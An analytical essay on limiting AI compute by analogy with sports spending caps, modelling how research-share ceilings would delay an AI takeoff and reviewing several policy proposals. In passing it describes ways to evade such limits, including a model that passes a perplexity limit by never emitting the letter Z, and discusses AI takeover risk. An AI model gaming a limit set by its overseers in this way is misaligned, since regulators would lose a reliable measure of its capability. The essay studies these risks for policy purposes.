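The formula counts clock cycles, so a processor that does more in each cycle gives a team more simulation for the same allowance. Mercedes chose its processors for this reason. In Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices*, Simon Williams, who ran the team's aerodynamic software, said the aim was to maximise "the work that the CFD solve can do per clock cycle". The new AMD chips improved performance by 20 per cent, compared with the usual one or two per cent for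 a new generation.

In an account published by AMD, Williams also recalled that around 2012 the company made a custom processor called Fangio that was "pushing the boundaries of the regulations". It was a standard AMD chip with a reduced capacity for floating-point arithmetic, the kind that simulations mostly use. The reduction seems useful only if the rules at the time counted a chip's rated arithmetic against a team's limit and the simulation couldn't use all of it anyway. Under the present rules, a team could not keep such a chip to itself.

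Before 2021, simulation and wind tunnel testing shared one allowance, so a team could shift effort towards whichever gave better results. The FIA then set a separate limit for each. Teams could no longer trade one for the other, but they could still find a substitute for both.

That substitute is AI: a team that has simulated thousands of shapes can train a model on the results to predict how air will flow over a new one, without solving the equations again. The FIA treats machine learning on simulation results as post-processing, which is part of a restricted simulation. But the computing allowance covers only the solver, the program that solves the equations, so a team can use as much computing as it can afford to learn from each simulation.

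Racing Bulls has bought software of this kind from Neural Concept. According to The Engineer's *VCARB F1 team accelerates car design with AI*, the software makes fast predictions alongside conventional simulation, so engineers can evaluate thousands of design variants. IBM Research built a similar model for Dallara, which makes racing cars. It compared the model's predictions with conventional simulation on several versions of a rear diffuser, the part under the back of a car that helps it grip the track. The companies that sell these tools have an interest in making them sound decisive, so it is hard to know how much lap time the tools save.

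Computing that falls outside the simulation limit still costs money, so it should count towards the cost cap, though sponsorship complicates the accounting. The Next Web's *AI is now an F1 sponsor, a strategist, and a tech director* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, supplies computing for Aston Martin's simulations, and that people in the sport are debating how the cap should treat donated chips, cloud credits and engineers on loan. The financial regulations already apply the fair-value rule to exchange transactions as well as to related parties, but someone still has to set a value for an engineer on loan.

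None of this is necessarily a failure for Formula 1. The FIA says it restricts aerodynamic testing to control costs and stop teams' activities from escalating. If Mercedes gets 20 per cent more simulation from the same allowance, its car gets faster and costs stay under control. A limit meant to slow AI would be less effective, because every efficiency gain would offset some of the slowdown.

### Five ways to count AI compute

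The designer of a limit on AI could count the operations in each training run, all the chip-hours a developer uses, the share of those chip-hours that goes to capability research, the money it spends on compute, or the electric power it draws. A developer could then look for progress in ways the limit doesn't cover, such as finding better algorithms, getting more out of finished models through inference, learning from a rival's outputs, or buying better or cheaper chips.

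| Measure | Better algorithms | Heavier inference | Learning from a rival's outputs | Better or cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted |
| Total chip-hours | Missed | Counted | Missed | Faster chips missed, unless the rule adjusts for speed |
| Share for capability research | Missed | Counted if used for research | Missed | Missed, because the share applies to a larger total |
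| Money | Missed | Counted | Only the price of the outputs | Missed |
| Electric power | Missed | Counted | Missed | More efficient chips missed |

Operations per training run are the easiest to define. A developer can estimate them from the size of the model and the amount of data it trains on, and the figure doesn't depend on the price or make of the chips. But final training runs are only a small part of research compute, and a limit on each run would still allow any number of smaller experiments. It also wouldn't cover uses of the finished model, such as running thousands of copies to do research.

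Counting all chip-hours closes these gaps. The rule could copy Formula 1 and multiply the number of chips by the hours they run and by their rated speed, so that a new chip uses up the allowance faster than an old one. The experience of Mercedes suggests that developers would respond by keeping their chips busier. AI chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so reducing that wait would allow more training within the same allowance. Developers would also look for chips that outperform their rated speed in training, as Fangio apparently did in simulation.

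A rule could instead count the operations that chips perform. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes a cap on operations from a cap on hardware. A cap on operations would limit how many each developer may perform in a given period, such as 10²¹ a month, and would be enforced by allocating cloud computing centrally or by building counters into the chips. A cap on hardware would limit the combined speed of the chips a developer may own and use. A limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second, for example, would allow five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s.

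Inspectors would find it easier to count chips than operations, especially with a central register and some way to verify where each chip is. But a developer under a hardware cap can do more computation by running its chips for longer, which an operations cap would limit.

Gan's common rule controls the share of chip-hours spent on capability research. It targets the research directly and leaves a developer free to serve as many customers as it can. But under a fixed share, the research allowance grows with the developer's total compute. If that total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the developer can use four times as much computing for research after a year. A ceiling on the number of research chip-hours would avoid this and remove the incentive to serve more customers just to raise the research allowance.

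Under either version, auditors would have to decide which work counts as capability research. Formula 1's new treatment of staff suggests a crude way to reduce disputes. An engineer who does any Formula 1 work now usually counts in full, and a group of chips that runs any capability research could likewise count in full as research. Developers would have to declare their research chips in advance, as Formula 1 teams declare their processors, and could no longer use customers' idle chips for experiments overnight. That would waste some computing, but checking groups of chips would be much easier than checking millions of separate computing jobs.

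One advantage of counting money is that companies already keep accounts of it and auditors check them. A single spending figure can also cover both owned and rented compute. But a dollar buys more computing every year. Barnett cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about 3.7 times as much computing after five years.

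A dollar also buys more computing power for some developers than for others. Google designs many of its own AI chips, while a developer that buys from Nvidia also pays Nvidia's profit margin. Formula 1 has a milder version of this problem with wages, so it lets teams in expensive countries, such as Audi in Switzerland, adjust their costs. An adjustment for chips would be harder to calculate, because the prices often come from contracts between companies that also own shares in each other.

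Electric power is the only one of the five that an outsider could measure without much help from the developer. A large data centre needs a grid connection or its own power station, and both are difficult to hide. But meter readings don't show how much of the power went to research and how much to customer service, and a developer could get more computing from the same power by switching to more efficient chips. Power would work better as a check on other figures. For example, if a developer reports that half its chips were idle in March, its electricity bill for that month should be lower.

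None of these measures deals with learning from a rival's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and gains part of the benefit of the rival's research without repeating it. The rival did the computing that produced the answers, and probably recorded it as serving a customer, which a limit on research would not cover. Formula 1 counts outside simulations toward a team's limit if the team receives the results. An AI rule could similarly count the computing behind any outputs a developer trains on toward that developer's limit, provided that someone could find out where its training data came from.

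### How much research would survive a cap

None of the five measures counts better algorithms either. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget of operations could do two years from now what would take nine times that budget today. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a cap might slow these improvements as well.

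Barnett tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The developers of these models, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had published unusually full descriptions of how they built them. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in its experiments, and noted the combined speed of the chips used. Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under caps of different sizes.

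A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Some of the most important ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design on which modern language models are based, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at its full rated speed could do that many in about eleven hours.

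Caps on operations and caps on hardware would also block different innovations. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which their inventors could test without training a whole model. But some of the nine needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second, about as much as 50 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would have blocked it, but a cap on operations would not.

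Research has come to require more compute since then. The number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year for innovations that needed significant compute, and the amount of hardware grew by about 2.1 a year across all innovations. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will require around 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need significant compute will take 10²⁴ operations. Barnett suggests that caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress. But they would also be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so a government would have to limit training very severely to have a moderate effect on research.

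The study may make caps look weaker than they are. It counts only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts, the earlier work an idea built on, and much of the later testing needed to show that the idea still works in a much larger model. These omissions could explain why OpenAI spent billions of dollars on research compute in a year when a typical published innovation seems to have cost so little. If most of that money went toward finding out which ideas work at full size, a cap would hurt more than the 36 papers suggest.

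But the researchers in the study had plenty of compute and little reason to conserve it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or look for ideas that take less compute to test. Barnett therefore expects the simple count to overstate a cap's effect. Formula 1 teams have adapted in the same way, by choosing their processors carefully and training AI on old simulations.

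The sample also has limits. It gives every innovation the same weight, so the half that would still have happened under a cap could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. It leaves out secret methods from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason, and post-training has used more compute since then. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek's model are DeepSeek's own, perhaps partly because companies tend to cite their own work.

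Even so, it would take a very large error for a cap on compute to limit ideas effectively. The cap would mainly limit how far a developer could scale those ideas up, and that effect would fade as algorithms improved. The FIA promises to revise its simulation limits periodically as simulation methods advance. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a limit on operations would have to fall by two thirds every year to keep the same level of capability out of reach. A limit in dollars would have to fall by about three quarters, because chips would also get cheaper.

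## Setting a ceiling

Once a league has decided what to count, it has to decide how much to allow. American leagues and Formula 1 mostly set the same limit for every competitor, while European football mostly lets each club spend in proportion to its size. The best-developed proposals for AI also set limits in proportion to size.

### The same limit for everyone

The National Football League (NFL) gives all 32 of its clubs the same limit on player pay. The cap started at $34.6 million in 1994 and reached $279.2 million by 2025. The National Hockey League (NHL) adopted a hard cap in 2005, after a dispute with its players over the cap led to the cancellation of a full season. Formula 1's $215 million cap also applies equally to Ferrari and the smallest team.

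The two American leagues adjust their caps by formula. Each league and its players' union agree on the players' share of league revenue, about 48 per cent in the NFL and 50 per cent in the NHL. They then forecast the revenue and divide the players' share among the clubs. When the pandemic emptied the stadiums, the NFL's cap fell from $198.2 million in 2020 to $182.5 million in 2021.

A cap tied to revenue stops clubs from outspending each other, but it does little to hold down their total spending, which rises and falls with revenue. Formula 1 instead adjusts its cap for inflation and the number of races, so the limit doesn't rise just because the sport has earned more.

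Both American leagues also set a floor. In the 2026–27 season an NHL club must spend between $76.9 million and $104 million on players, 15 per cent either side of a midpoint. NFL clubs must spend at least 90 per cent of the cap on average over three years. Without a floor, an owner could field a cheap team, lose most games and still collect an equal share of the television money.

### A share of each club's revenue

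UEFA's squad cost rule limits what a club spends on players' and coaches' wages, agents' fees and the yearly cost of past transfers. Since 2025 the limit has been 70 per cent of the club's revenue, including its profits from selling players. UEFA phased the rule in, with limits of 90 per cent in 2023 and 80 per cent in 2024. The Premier League adopted a similar rule for the 2026–27 season with a limit of 85 per cent. English clubs that qualify for European competitions must also meet UEFA's limit.

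Under the 85 per cent rule, a club with revenue of £700 million may spend £595 million, and a club with revenue of £200 million may spend £170 million. The richer club can still spend three and a half times as much, the same ratio as if both spent all their revenue. If both clubs' revenues grow by 10 per cent, the ratio stays the same and the gap between their limits widens from £425 million to £467.5 million.

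Now suppose the poorer club gets a new owner willing to put in £400 million a year. Without a rule, the club could almost match its rival. Under the 85 per cent rule, its limit stays at £170 million, because a gift from an owner isn't revenue.

| Rule | Rich club spends | Poorer club spends | Rich club's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and each spends its revenue | £700m | £200m | 78% |
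| None, and an owner gives the poorer club £400m | £700m | £600m | 54% |
| 85 per cent of revenue | £595m | £170m | 78% |
| 85 per cent of revenue, and never above £550m | £550m | £170m | 76% |
| Hard cap of £200m | £200m | £200m | 50% |

In the simple contest model, the last column is also the rich club's chance of winning. The ratio cap saves both clubs money without changing the odds. It also removes the quickest way for a small club to become a big one.

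The £550 million limit in the table resembles one that Premier League clubs rejected in November 2025. Under that plan, called anchoring, no club could have spent more than five times what the bottom club received from the league in television and prize money. The bottom club had received about £109 million in the previous season, so the limit would have been a little under £550 million. Twelve clubs voted against the plan, seven voted for it and one abstained. At the same meeting, the clubs approved the 85 per cent rule by 14 votes to 6.

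Anchoring would have affected only the few richest clubs, and they could still have spent more than three times as much as the poorer club in the example. But it would have been the only limit that a rich club could not raise by increasing its income. The richest clubs feared losing players to Real Madrid, which faced no such limit. AI developers could make the same objection about foreign rivals.

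### What caps did to club finances

European football's finances improved after UEFA introduced its break-even rule, which limited how far a club's football spending could exceed its football income. The rule covered clubs' accounts from 2011. By UEFA's figures, Europe's top-division clubs together lost about €1.7 billion that year. Their combined loss then shrank every year, and in 2017 they made a combined profit of about €600 million.

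Clubs' total wages still rose, however, from about €8.6 billion in 2011 to more than €12 billion in 2017. Revenue grew faster, from roughly €13 billion to €20 billion, so the share spent on wages fell from about 65 to about 62 per cent. That three-point drop equals €600 million of 2017 revenue, so wage restraint accounts for about a quarter of the €2.3 billion improvement. The rest came from transfers and from other costs growing more slowly than revenue.

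Even that quarter isn't all due to the rule. New television contracts can raise a club's income faster than it can renegotiate its players' wages, and 2011, the starting year, was unusually bad. But in earlier booms clubs had spent nearly all their extra income, and this time they kept some of it. The rule probably helped, though the totals alone can't show by how much. The clubs also still depended heavily on growth. When revenue collapsed in the pandemic, players' contracts stayed in force and the large losses returned.

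In *Financial Fair Play in European Football* (2014), Thomas Peeters and Stefan Szymanski tried to isolate the rule's effect by simulating leagues with and without it. In their simulations, a binding break-even rule cut payrolls considerably and revenue by much less, so clubs became more profitable. Players and ambitious clubs with rich owners were worse off, while clubs that already had large revenues found it easier to stay on top. These results were predictions from a model, made before the rule had been in force for long.

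Later events fit the prediction fairly well. Chelsea and Manchester City both rose by spending their owners' money before the rule took effect. Newcastle United, which a Saudi state fund bought in 2021, has had to grow much more slowly. Bayern Munich won eleven German titles in a row from 2013 to 2023, but it was already Germany's richest club and earned large sums from the Champions League, so it might have dominated anyway. Leicester City also won the English title in 2016 despite a modest budget.

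Formula 1's equal cap should have been better at helping weaker teams catch up. By most estimates, the richest teams were spending around $400 million a year before 2021, so they had to cut back while the smaller ones did not. Yet Red Bull won 17 of the 22 races in 2022 and 21 of 22 in 2023. Four teams won races in 2024, when McLaren took its first team title since 1998. McLaren's recovery suggests the cap may have worked slowly. But Formula 1 also redesigned its cars in 2022 and gave slower teams more aerodynamic testing, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most.

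A limit on yearly spending also doesn't remove advantages bought before it began. A team that built an excellent wind tunnel before 2021 kept it, while its rivals had to pay for one within the rules. An AI developer that had the best model and the most chips when a spending limit began would have the same kind of advantage.

The cap's effect on Formula 1's finances is easier to see. Investors valued McLaren's racing business at £560 million in 2020 and at more than £3 billion in 2025. The sport's payments to its teams grew by only about a quarter between 2019 and 2024. Sponsorship also grew, helped by the sport's new popularity in America, but the cap limited how much of the extra money teams could spend on their cars. Before 2021, a team that raised another $50 million in sponsorship would have spent it on its car, and its rivals would have had to respond. Now a team at the cap has to keep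 most of it as profit.

This is why the kind of cap matters when revenue is growing. Extra revenue becomes profit under a fixed cap, while UEFA's rule lets a club spend up to 70 pence of every extra pound on its squad. AI developers' compute is growing far faster than any sports league's revenue, so a proportional limit on compute would also loosen far faster.

### Floors and ceilings for AI compute

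In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the US government require each frontier developer to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave about 5 per cent for capability research, including training, experiments and running AI models that do research. Unlike the NHL's spending floor, which makes clubs spend more on winning, these floors would make developers put less compute into the race by committing nearly all of it to customers and safety research.

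A developer could get around the customer floor by having a friendly customer use its models to generate training data and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers do.

The safety floor has a harder problem, because much research makes models both safer and more capable, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two. Under the proposal, developers would have to publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety compute, with a few exceptions. A developer that used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But if developers have to publish too much, they may keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The floor would therefore start at about 5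 per cent and rise to 25 per cent once the publication rules worked.

The same proposal includes several alternatives, some simpler and some more complicated. A government in a hurry could set the customer floor at 100 per cent, which would amount to a pause. Other options are to let developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research, or to cap each company's estimated risk of causing a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project thought a risk cap would be best if competent assessors ran it, but also the easiest to abuse, because a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked.

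By November, two of the group's researchers had a simpler design. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping capability research at 15 per cent of compute, starting in January 2027. Developers could divide the rest as they liked among customers, safeguards and safety research. Any work that made models more capable would count towards the 15 per cent, even if it also made them safer.

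An example disclosure shows how large a change this might be. The imaginary developer uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 19 per cent for customers, 4 per cent for safety classifiers that detect misuse and 4 per cent for other research. The rest is idle or unclassified. The developer later trains on outputs from part of the customers' share, equal to 2 per cent of total compute, so about 66 per cent of the total contributes to capabilities. To comply, the developer would have to move roughly three quarters of that 66 per cent to other uses.

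Both proposals are ratio caps, so they preserve the gap between developers much as the Premier League's rule preserves the gap between clubs. If one developer has compute equal to 4 million H100 chips and another has 1 million, a 15 per cent ceiling allows them 600,000 and 150,000 for capability research. The larger developer keeps its fourfold advantage, which makes it more likely to agree to the ceiling than to a hard cap of 150,000 each, which would remove that advantage.

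A rich backer could help a challenger more easily in AI than in football, though, because buying chips for a developer raises its compute, while an owner's gift doesn't raise a club's revenue. The challenger would have to buy nearly seven chips for each one it used for capability research, and find customers or safety projects for the rest. That would be expensive, but a developer with plenty of customers would recover much of the cost.

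The effect of a percentage ceiling also depends on which total it is based on. Google's data centres run its search engine and YouTube as well as AI, so a ceiling of 15 per cent of all Google's computing might allow much more AI research than 15 per cent of the computing it uses for AI.

A safety floor can also reduce risk without a ceiling on capability research, if the compute comes from customers. In the companion paper on compute allocation, Gan assumes a regulator that limits both how much service customers lose and how long any advance in capability may be delayed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

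That result depends on the limits Gan chose and on developers not responding by racing faster, though they do in Gan's paper on racing. The AI Futures floors instead take compute away from capability research, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives.

### How much delay a ceiling would buy

Gan has a formula for how limiting capability research changes the length of the takeoff. In it, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, when developers put 50 per cent of their compute into that research.

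The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that total compute doubles every six months. The second is that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. The third is that better AI speeds up research, and that the speedup at a given level of capability is the same however long it took to reach that level.

Getting from the start of the takeoff to the end therefore takes a fixed amount of accumulated research. If a developer keeps its research share constant, its research compute doubles every six months and its pace doubles every twelve. Adding up the research done over T months gives a total proportional to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1), where x is the research share. This has to equal the total on the full-speed path, where x is 50 per cent and T is 18 months:

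2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Halving the research share to 25 per cent delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months. In the last bracket, 2 to the power of 1.5 is 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Multiplying by √2 gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59, which is 2 to the power of 1.842. T is therefore 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months.

For a ceiling of 15 per cent, √(50/15) is 1.83 and the right-hand side is 4.34, so T is 25.4 months, a delay of 7.4 months.

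| Research share | Length of takeoff | Delay | Length if compute did not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 months | none | 18.0 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months | 25.5 months |
| 15% | 25.4 months | 7.4 months | 32.9 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 10.2 months | 40.2 months |
| 7.7% | 30.0 months | 12.0 months | 45.9 months |
| 5% | 33.1 months | 15.1 months | 56.9 months |

The last column assumes that compute stays constant and that a takeoff at full speed still takes 18 months. The 15 per cent ceiling would then delay the takeoff by nearly 15 months, twice as long as when compute grows.

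The table also shows why leaks matter. The August floors leave 5 per cent of compute for capability research, but the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. Raising the effective share from 5 to 10 per cent shortens Gan's takeoff by about five months.

Holding research to a constant share of compute can delay a takeoff by only a limited time. Cutting the share from 50 to 15 per cent leaves a developer with three tenths of the research compute it would otherwise have had. If its total compute doubles every six months, it makes up that loss in 10.4 months. From then on, it has at least as much research compute as it would have had 10.4 months earlier without the cut, so the delay can't exceed 10.4 months, however strongly research depends on compute.

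For the same reason, Gan's assumption of a square root matters less than it might seem. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as depending on compute to the power of 0.45, where Gan uses 0.5. Putting 0.45 into Gan's formula shortens takeoff under a 15 per cent ceiling from 25.4 to 25.0 months.

### Why the AI Futures estimate is longer

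Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent ceiling starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. That is nearly five months longer than Gan's formula gives. In Gan's model, a one-year delay requires a ceiling of 7.7 per cent.

Part of the difference could come from how much developers devote to capability research before the limit. Gan's developers devote 50 per cent, while the one in Larsen and Dean's example devotes 66 per cent, and cutting 66 per cent to 15 is a bigger change. If Gan's 18 months applied to a developer starting at 66 per cent, the formula would give a delay of 9.3 months. If compute also doubled every ten months instead of every six, the delay would be almost exactly a year.

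The two estimates also cover different periods. Gan's begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, whereas the ceiling would start on a fixed date, whether or not AI could do so by then. Any slowdown before AI could automate that work would add to the AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay but not to Gan's. The AI Futures Project also uses a more detailed model of how training, experiments and automated researchers contribute to progress, while Gan combines them into a single quantity of research compute.

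Both figures are estimates, and Larsen and Dean call theirs rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. But both estimates suggest that a ceiling that took away most of a developer's research compute would gain roughly seven months to a year. Larsen and Dean think that most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want to use the year to agree on something more durable.

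How long the delay needs to be depends partly on when it starts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. The forecast is based largely on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

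Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration, because Anthropic also had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. If so, limiting research compute would remove more of that acceleration than METR's estimate implies.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If China did not adopt a ceiling too, the United States could therefore keep its own for about a year before losing the lead.

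### When the delay comes

A constant ceiling also mostly delays the less dangerous part of the takeoff. In Gan's model, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same amount of compute. At full speed, developers take about 15 months to get through the first half of the capability scale and 3 months to get through the second. Under a 15 per cent ceiling, the same formula gives about 21.9 months for the first half and 3.5 for the second. So nearly seven of the 7.4 months of delay come in the first half, although Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second.

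The early delay is still useful, because what safety researchers learn in those months makes later models less dangerous. But the AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of its own floors. It would prefer more of the delay to come late, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI could help more with safety research. A ceiling that fell over time would do this better than a constant one. UEFA lowered its limit from 90 to 70 per cent in two steps, though it did so to give clubs time to adjust.

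A nine-month lag on the models developers may use for research would do little while models were improving slowly and much more once they were improving fast. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a percentage ceiling about as good as such a lag, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since the ceiling slows research immediately and the lag has more effect later.

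### Absolute limits on training

A regulator could also set the same limit for every developer, as the NFL does for its clubs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues that governments should be able to stop any training run above a threshold. It mentions figures common in regulatory proposals, such as 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a group of chips. At full speed, such a group would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours.

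An absolute limit would not rise with a developer's compute, so it would avoid the main weakness of a fixed share. It would still allow more capability every year as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, and lower it when a new model uses less compute to match an older one. Sports caps almost always rise, so leagues have little experience persuading competitors to accept a lower limit every year.

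Another option is to limit the result of training instead of the compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Pachocki proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Such limits would account for gains from better algorithms, which a limit on compute cannot do.

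Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, however, because their models split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, the one that uses more tokens has a smaller average error per token. Anthropic would therefore appear closer to the limit than it was. A shared test that measured errors per character would avoid this.

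Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a highly capable model could pass any limit by never producing the letter Z, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might look like legitimate changes to how a model is trained. The limit also wouldn't cover improvements made after pretraining, and Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could build on.

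### What happens when a ceiling is lifted

In 2010 the NFL played a season without a salary cap, because its agreement with the players was about to expire. Washington and Dallas moved pay from later years into that season, when it would not count toward a cap. The league later took $36 million of cap space from Washington and $10 million from Dallas.

AI developers could prepare for the end of a ceiling in a similar way. Under a limit on training, they could keep finding better algorithms and use them all at once when the limit ended. Under a limit on the research share, they could keep buying chips to serve customers, then switch those chips to research when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang and point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates one.

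Gan's formula can be used to roughly estimate the delay from a temporary ceiling. Suppose a 15 per cent ceiling applied for the first year of the takeoff and developers then immediately returned to 50 per cent. In that year they would have done a little over half as much research as at full speed. But by then their compute would be four times as large and their research twice as fast as at the start, so they would reach the end of the takeoff after 20.6 months, only 2.6 months later than without the ceiling.

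## Taxing spending instead of forbidding it

Major League Baseball has had a luxury tax since 2003 but no salary cap, so a club willing to pay the tax can spend as much as it likes on players. A tax on compute would similarly let AI developers use as much compute as they like if they pay the tax.

### How baseball taxes payrolls

Baseball's luxury tax, officially the competitive balance tax, had a threshold of $241 million in 2025. The tax rate depended on how far a club exceeded the threshold and how many years in a row it had done so.

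| Part of the payroll | First year over | Second year | Third year or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $241m to $261m | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| $261m to $281m | 32% | 42% | 62% |
| $281m to $301m | 62.5% | 75% | 95% |
| Above $301m | 80% | 90% | 110% |

The Los Angeles Dodgers had a taxable payroll of $417,341,608, according to CBS Sports' *Dodgers rack up record-smashing $169 million luxury tax bill*. They were above the luxury tax threshold for the fifth year in a row, so they paid the highest rates. They owed $10 million on the first $20 million above the threshold, $12.4 million on the next $20 million and $19 million on the $20 million after that. On the remaining $116.3 million they owed 110 per cent, or about $128 million. The total was $169.4 million, or 96 cents for every dollar over the threshold. A club with the same payroll that exceeded the threshold for the first time would have owed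 about $116 million.

A club that spends one season below the threshold returns to the lowest rates. Toronto got below it in 2024 by trading players away mid-season, and saved about $21 million in tax the following year, as the Associated Press reported in *Dodgers to pay record $169M luxury tax*.

Clubs owed $402.6 million in luxury tax for 2025. The first $3.5 million pays for player benefits. Half of the rest, almost $200 million, goes into players' retirement accounts, and the other half goes into a fund for clubs that receive shared revenue and have raised their local income from sources other than broadcasting. In 2024 the league and the players' union agreed that the fund could also pay up to $15 million each to clubs whose local broadcasting income had fallen, according to the Associated Press' *World Series champion Dodgers top MLB luxury tax at $103 million*. A fund for AI safety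 research would probably also attract requests to cover other needs.

### What the Dodgers' bills show

Eight clubs paid a total of $209 million in tax for 2023, according to Brooklyn Law School's *Baseball Caps*. Nine clubs paid $311.3 million for 2024, and nine paid for 2025. The Dodgers' bill rose from $103 million for 2024 to $169.4 million for 2025, and they won the World Series in both years.

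The Dodgers then spent more despite the tax. Miller (2026), in *The 2026 Dodgers and Top 10 Most Expensive MLB Payrolls*, estimated their taxable payroll for 2026 at a record $433.1 million and their tax at more than $180 million. Milwaukee, which spent about a quarter as much, beat them in four straight games in the playoffs and went on to win the World Series.

The New York Mets are a similar case. In 2022 baseball added its highest tax band largely to curb spending by their owner, Steve Cohen, and people in the sport nicknamed it the Cohen Tax. The Mets paid $320 million in tax over the next four years without winning a title.

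Clubs closer to the threshold seem to care about it. Atlanta dropped below it in 2025 after paying the tax for two years, and the Chicago Cubs began the 2026 season $25,000 under it.

MLB argues that the tax has failed. *Breaking down team payroll disparity in MLB* (2026), an article on the league's website, reports that the five biggest spenders outspent the five smallest by 4.8 to 1 in 2025, the widest gap since at least 1985. The Associated Press' *The Dodgers shattered MLB's spending record at $515 million in 2025* (2026) puts the ratio at 4.7, up from 3.6 in 2021. Both ratios count the tax itself as spending, which the players' union objects to. Without the tax, the top five clubs' spending drops from $1.93 billion to $1.53 billion and the ratio falls to about 3.7. Clubs owed little tax in 2021, so the gap in what they pay players has hardly changed since. The tax may have kept that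 gap from growing, but hasn't closed it.

### A tax in the contest model

The three clubs in the earlier example each spend £20 million competing for a prize of £90 million. Suppose the league puts a 100 per cent tax on their spending. A pound's worth of players now costs two pounds, so each club stops when another pound's worth would add less than two pounds to its expected winnings. This cuts each club's spending on players, before tax, to £10 million, the same as under the cap.

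But each club also pays £10 million in tax, so its expected profit stays at £10 million, compared with £20 million under the cap. The league collects £30 million, and if it returns the money in equal shares, each club does as well as it did under the cap.

A club would also gain more by cheating under a tax than under a cap. It would gain about £5 million by secretly breaking the cap, but about £15 million by hiding all its spending from the tax collector, because it would avoid the tax as well as outspend its rivals.

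A tax that starts at a threshold, like baseball's, can have the same effect without collecting any money. If the 100 per cent rate applies only above £10 million, each club spends exactly £10 million and owes no tax.

All of this changes if one club values winning much more than the others do. Suppose winning is worth £360 million to one rich club and still £90 million to each of the other two.

| Rule | Rich club spends | Each other club spends | Rich club's chance | Tax collected |
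|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £62.2m | £8.9m | 78% | none |
| 100% tax on all spending | £31.1m | £4.4m | 78% | £40m |
| 100% tax above £10m | £40m | £10m | 67% | £30m |
| Cap of £10m | £10m | £10m | 33% | none |

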